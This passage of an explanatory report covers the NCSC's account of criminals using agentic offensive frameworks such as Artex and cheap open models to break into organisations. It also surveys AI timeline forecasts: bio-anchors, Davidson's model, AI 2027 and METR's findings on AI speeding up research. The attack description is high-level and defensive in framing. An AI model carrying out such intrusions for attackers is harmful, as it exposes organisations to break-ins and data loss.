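AI's effect on security has been easier to see. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks with what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs that direct AI agents to look for ways into a computer system. Security specialists created these frameworks to test their own organisations' defences, but criminals now combine them with cheap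 open models or illegally resold access to better ones. Attackers reportedly used the best-known framework, Artex, to break into systems at the European Commission in October.

The frameworks haven't given attackers any new abilities. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the frameworks exploit are new and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists default passwords, leaked login details and badly configured systems among the usual ways attackers get in.

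Lower costs are enough to explain the rise. Suppose one organisation in 1,000 has left a password exposed, and breaking in would earn a criminal $10,000. If a person spends $50 worth of time checking each organisation, finding a victim costs $50,000 on average, so the search loses money. If an AI agent can check each one for $1, finding a victim costs $1,000 on average, and the criminal can profitably check every organisation, including small ones that nobody had bothered to attack before.

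The size of the rise is uncertain because the NCSC did not publish a count. In the year to August 2026, before the rise, it received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The security firm Infrawatch has found attack frameworks running on 8,105 computers, but some of those may belong to legitimate testers. Agents generate a lot of detectable activity when they probe a system, so defenders may notice a larger share of AI-assisted attacks than of careful human ones. Total damage may not have risen as fast as the number of reports.

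### Why the total effects are still small

Slow diffusion, weak capability and poor measurement could each explain why AI has hardly changed national output. A rough calculation helps compare them. The executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If all workers did the same and got twice as much done in that time, they would produce about 3.8% more in a 40-hour week. If only a sixth of that gain reached the final product, as when programmers made 180% more commits but 30% more releases, output would rise by about 0.6%.

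Spread over three years, that is 0.2% a year. A gain that small could easily go undetected in official statistics, and few executives would notice it at their own firms. But even with poor measurement, an effect of 5% or 10% would appear in at least one of the surveys, payroll records or productivity figures.

If the workers in this example used AI for 15 hours a week instead of 1.5, output would rise by about 6%. If they kept to 1.5 hours but the whole gain reached the final product, output would rise by 3.8%. Light use is therefore probably the main reason the totals are small, followed by the work that people still do at later stages. More capable AI could reduce some of that later work, because a company could skip more of its human checks if AI made fewer mistakes.

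Light use may reflect weak capability, since people have little reason to spend hours with a tool that often fails. The cyberattacks suggest that this is only part of the explanation, because criminals got large results from cheap open models that are less capable than the ones many office workers already have. But it is easy to tell whether a break-in has worked and to try again if it hasn't, and the criminals didn't have to preserve old code or wait for colleagues to review their work.

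## When do forecasters expect disruption, and why do they disagree?

AI has hardly changed national output so far, but some forecasters think it may be able to do all white-collar work by the end of 2027. Some economists expect it to add only a few per cent to output by 2040. Both could be right if AI is adopted slowly, but forecasters also start from different evidence. Some estimate how much compute an advanced AI would need, some extend recent trends in what AI can do, and others rely on expert judgment or models of economic growth.

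### Biological anchors

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI safety, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) treated compute as the main constraint and estimated when a developer could afford to train a model that would count as transformative AI once many copies of it were running. Any effect on society would come after that date.

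Nobody knew how much compute the run would take. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and considered six ways to estimate the computation needed to produce something like it. The FLOP figures below come from Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, and the dates come from a simplified version of the calculation.

| Anchor | What the training run would have to match | FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Affordable in |
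|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 2027 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | Learning from attempts that last up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 2037 |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 2040 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | Learning from attempts that last up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2045 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | Learning from attempts that last up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 2055 |
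| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 2072 |

"Horizon" means how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts words, but might take months for one that runs a company. Longer attempts take more compute, so the compute estimates for the three brain-sized networks differ by a factor of 100,000. Cotra gave these three 65% of the weight, evolution and the genome 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. She left the last 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were too low.

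To find when a developer could afford each run, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest run would double every two years from 2025 until it reached 1% of the richest country's GDP. The dates in the table assume that $1 billion bought 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, that algorithms were four times as efficient that year as in 2020, and that spending stops rising at $300 billion. Under these assumptions, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year until 2041 and 1.7-fold a year afterwards. Cotra's full model gave an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

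Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 projection that strong AI would arrive in 2010. Yudkowsky didn't believe that the brain's computation shows how much a machine needs, and he expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Because many people would be looking for one, he expected them to find it well before 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares such a breakthrough to aeroplanes, which engineers could build by 1920 but not in 1900.

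No such break has happened, and AI has improved fairly smoothly as effective compute has grown. But Yudkowsky's conclusion that 2050 was too late now looks right. The odd choice of anchors mattered less than critics thought, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. Astral Codex Ten reports that using only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result.

The forecast went wrong mainly because effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the roughly 3.6-fold Cotra expected. About three-quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithms, which improved threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold. Cotra had based the estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on image classifiers. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months, and Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers couldn't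 test their methods on one directly. However, AlexNet's performance was easy to match by then, and algorithms improve faster on harder tasks. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the forecasting model.

This error alone moves the date by about a decade. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so reaching 10³⁵ takes twelve tenfold increases. That takes until about 2042 at 3.6-fold growth a year, but only until about 2032 at 10.7-fold growth.

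Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, made predictions that imply an even later date. In a 2022 tournament they predicted hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their answers into Cotra's model and got a median of about 2090.

In 2022 Cotra moved the median forecast to about 2040, partly having decided that automating most AI research would be enough to transform the world, even if AI couldn't yet do most other remote work. By November 2026 Cotra was at METR and said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

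### From partial to full automation

Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy kept Cotra's approach but added AI's own contribution to research. It estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this requires about 10,000 times as much effective compute, which would take about seven years at 3.6-fold growth a year. But the model's median was only about three years, because in the model AI speeds up research on chips and software as it takes over more tasks, and investors spend more.

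Davidson's median date for full automation was 2043. Astral Codex Ten describes a later check by John Crox, who put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. Crox kept Davidson's guess about how much compute full automation needs, so his result doesn't confirm it. But an error in that guess matters less when growth is fast. If full automation takes 1,000 times more effective compute than Davidson assumed, it arrives about three years later at 10.7-fold annual growth and more than five years later at 3.6-fold.

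### AI 2027 and its successors

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how automated programming could lead to superintelligence in 2027. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, had a median forecast of 2028, and other co-authors had later ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the co-authors, suggests treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

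The group now forecasts three main milestones, which are defined by AI's abilities rather than its use. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading laboratory would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher is one that a laboratory would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

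AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group estimated the date from trends in METR's time horizons, the leading AI company's revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. It trusts the programmer speed-up trend most, because it is clearer what speed-up would correspond to an Automated Coder than what time horizon or revenue would.

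In the simplest version, the speed-up minus one, or the "excess", doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The excess then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028. If programmers were already four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff said, it would take about 13 months and arrive in September 2027. If they were twice as fast but the excess doubled every seven months, it would arrive in early 2029.

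All three trends gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the group chose many inputs by judgment and admits it may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed its existing views.

METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, by crediting AI with 80% of the increase in a 1.9-fold speed-up. They had thought such a large effect very unlikely, and its probability was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development, whereas Lifland's median had been about 2030. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

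They tried several ways of dating that milestone:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
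| Use only runs of the August model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on data from one company. The February date also depends on taking METR's uncertain estimate as exact. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting such a result if AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, and a 10% chance if it hadn't. Someone who initially gave the speed-up a 4% chance should then raise that to only 20%. Lifland and colleagues had other evidence and may have been too sceptical before, so a larger change could be reasonable. But METR's range goes down to 1.3, which would leave little room for a large effect from AI.

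Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that automating AI research would quickly produce an AI that is better at all other work. Such an AI may need data from fields where collecting it is slow, and METR's report has no evidence about that because it studied whether AI is automating AI research. Sceptics have mostly doubted this later step from AI research to other work. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects it to be quick but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

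In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the METR report as strong evidence that laboratories will automate AI research sooner than Davidson had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Davidson argues that a twofold speed-up from extra research labour rules out the strictest views of the compute bottleneck, but not a bottleneck that appears later. If Anthropic's experimental compute also grew, as Tadepalli suspects, a strict bottleneck is still possible.

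Naam disputes the trends themselves. Influential forecasts imply that by 2027 AI will do tasks that take people years, but OpenAI's record of real work is far behind that pace. Laboratories could still automate AI research with less capable agents if they split projects into short tasks and check each one. But the record is a good reason to doubt that AI will be able to replace most office workers by 2028.

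### Why advanced AI might come soon or much later

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research extended the trend in time horizons and estimated that AI would succeed at month-long tasks 80% of the time in about four years. Greenblatt expected the growth of compute to slow at roughly the same time. If AI can automate its own research before then, it could keep progress going after the slowdown, but if it falls slightly short, the remaining progress toward that point could take many years.

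A toy calculation shows how much a slowdown in compute growth could delay advanced AI. Suppose that, from the start of 2026, advanced AI needs between 0 and 12 more tenfold increases in effective compute, with all values equally likely. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the chance of having reached advanced AI rises by about 8.6 percentage points a year, to 34% by 2030. If growth then falls to twofold a year, the chance rises by only 2.5 points a year, and the median arrival date is 2036 instead of 2031.

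Cotra's 2022 forecast had a similar shape, with a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The yearly chance averaged almost 4% in the late 2030s but only 1% in the 2040s, because Cotra expected the boom in spending to be unsustainable if it didn't produce transformative AI.

### What panels and individuals expect

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that the pace of AI progress would triple before 2029. They defined this as effective compute growing as much within two years as it had in the six years before 2024. For example, if effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

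METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that the median expert put the chance of acceleration at 20% and the median superforecaster put it at 8%. When the organisers asked them to suppose that AI was outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so such a result would remove most of their disagreement about acceleration.

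Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about how AI would affect society. The organisers asked them about extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving in a year, or a disaster as bad as Covid-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed that AI progress would speed up threefold or even tenfold, but the gap remained. The experts generally thought that such progress would mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI as capable as people across most fields. Superforecasters doubted that even AGI would have such effects, because of physical limits and because people would intervene.

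The medians come from only 18 participants, so a few different answers could shift them, and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The participants also answered before METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. That is less than a threefold acceleration and concerns only one company, but it happened with more than two years left in the forecast period.

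Question wording has large effects on forecasts, even in big surveys. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who on average gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many answers were rough impressions.

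Individual forecasts are often more specific. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. That ability is close to the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, and his forecast doesn't cover how the successor would affect the economy. Clark knows much more than outsiders about Anthropic's models, but he also works for a company that benefits when people expect rapid progress.

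In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster could kill very large numbers of people or someone could overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls this an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect such dangers in a few years. People who worry about AI takeover are a small community and react to the same reports, so ten of them changing their minds in the same month is much weaker evidence than ten separate discoveries.

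### Forecasts of economic growth

Economists mostly forecast when output will change, and many expect the changes to be small for a long time. Acemoglu estimated a 0.66% gain in productivity over ten years, and Jones and Tonetti forecast 4% more output by 2040. By contrast, Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model can produce growth rates of tens of per cent a year.

GATE combines a model of AI development with a model of the economy. Investors decide how much to spend on chips and research. The resulting effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do, and the extra output pays for more investment, so the share can keep rising until AI can do every task. In Acemoglu's formula, the share is an input fixed at 4.6%, so the formula cannot produce explosive growth however much AI improves.

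Compute prices illustrate how such growth might begin. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Nvidia's H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour in spring 2026, while a typical American white-collar worker earned about $50. At $2 an hour, a $30,000 chip takes 21 months to earn back its price, ignoring electricity and other costs. If the chip could do $50 worth of work an hour, it would take 25 days. Investors would then buy chips as fast as factories could make them.

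However, the return would fall as chips multiplied, and weak links might make it fall quickly. Models that produce rapid growth assume either that AI can do nearly every step or that people can easily replace the steps it can't do. GATE's date also depends on a guess about how much effective compute full automation needs, so it has the same weakness as Cotra's and Davidson's dates.

Forecasters also disagree about how quickly AI will diffuse. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* guesses that diffusion will take about ten years, because personal computers took about 20 and AI has so far spread faster. On that estimate, if AI could do all white-collar work in 2028, most workplaces would use it that way by about 2038. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades.

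### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have often been too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks, and gave an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) reports that the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours.

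By autumn, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about 40 hours. The January median was therefore too low, but the revised forecast may turn out too high. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough.

Greenblatt made similar errors. thezvi reports that Greenblatt expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that he also expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were about 20 times as long.

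Company leaders' predictions have more often been too bold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to write 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest. Anthropic reported reaching that share for its own code in September 2026, a year late, and it uses AI far more than most companies. Anthropic also predicted that late 2026 or early 2027 would bring "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for weeks.

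In 2025, Greenblatt gave that prediction about a 6% chance and worked out what should happen first if it were right. According to Redwood Research, AI would usually succeed by September 2026 at many-month engineering tasks inside an AI company. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Anthropic's models may be somewhat better, but the prediction would come true only with extraordinary progress in the next few months.

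The *AI 2027* scenario has a mixed record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to 75%. In August their group gave a range of 70–90%, with AI's contribution to research lagging furthest behind. After METR's report, they concluded that this contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. Most of that change came from new information about Anthropic, which shows that no one had been able to measure AI's contribution to research well, even though the scenario depends on it.

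The scenario's worst prediction greatly overestimated how important an issue the public would consider AI by mid-2026, judging by the survey its authors had chosen. It also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by then, which apparently hasn't happened. Earlier, in 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists.

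These cases support judging forecasts of AI's abilities separately from forecasts of its social effects, since a forecaster who was right about software may have no special insight into hospitals or governments. They don't show that forecasts of abilities will always be too cautious and forecasts of social effects always too bold.

The table shows how much particular assumptions change the forecasts.

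| Assumption | Earlier or faster | Later or slower |
|---|---|---|
| How fast effective compute grows | 10.7-fold a year: full automation possible in 2030 in Davidson's 2023 model | About 3.6-fold a year: 2043 |
| How much AI already speeds up AI research | 1.7-fold: Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, according to Lifland and colleagues | Much less: about 2030, Lifland's earlier median |
| How fast compute grows after 2028 | At the old rate: month-long tasks at 50% success in 2029 | More slowly: 2033, according to Whitfill and colleagues |
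| Whether skill at AI research carries over to other work | Quickly, as Zvi expects | Slowly, if other fields need new data, as Tadepalli thinks plausible |
| How long firms take to use a new ability | About ten years, according to Astral Codex Ten | Decades, according to Narayanan and Kapoor |
| How soon machines take over the last human steps | Soon: growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor | Late: output 4% higher by 2040, according to Jones and Tonetti |
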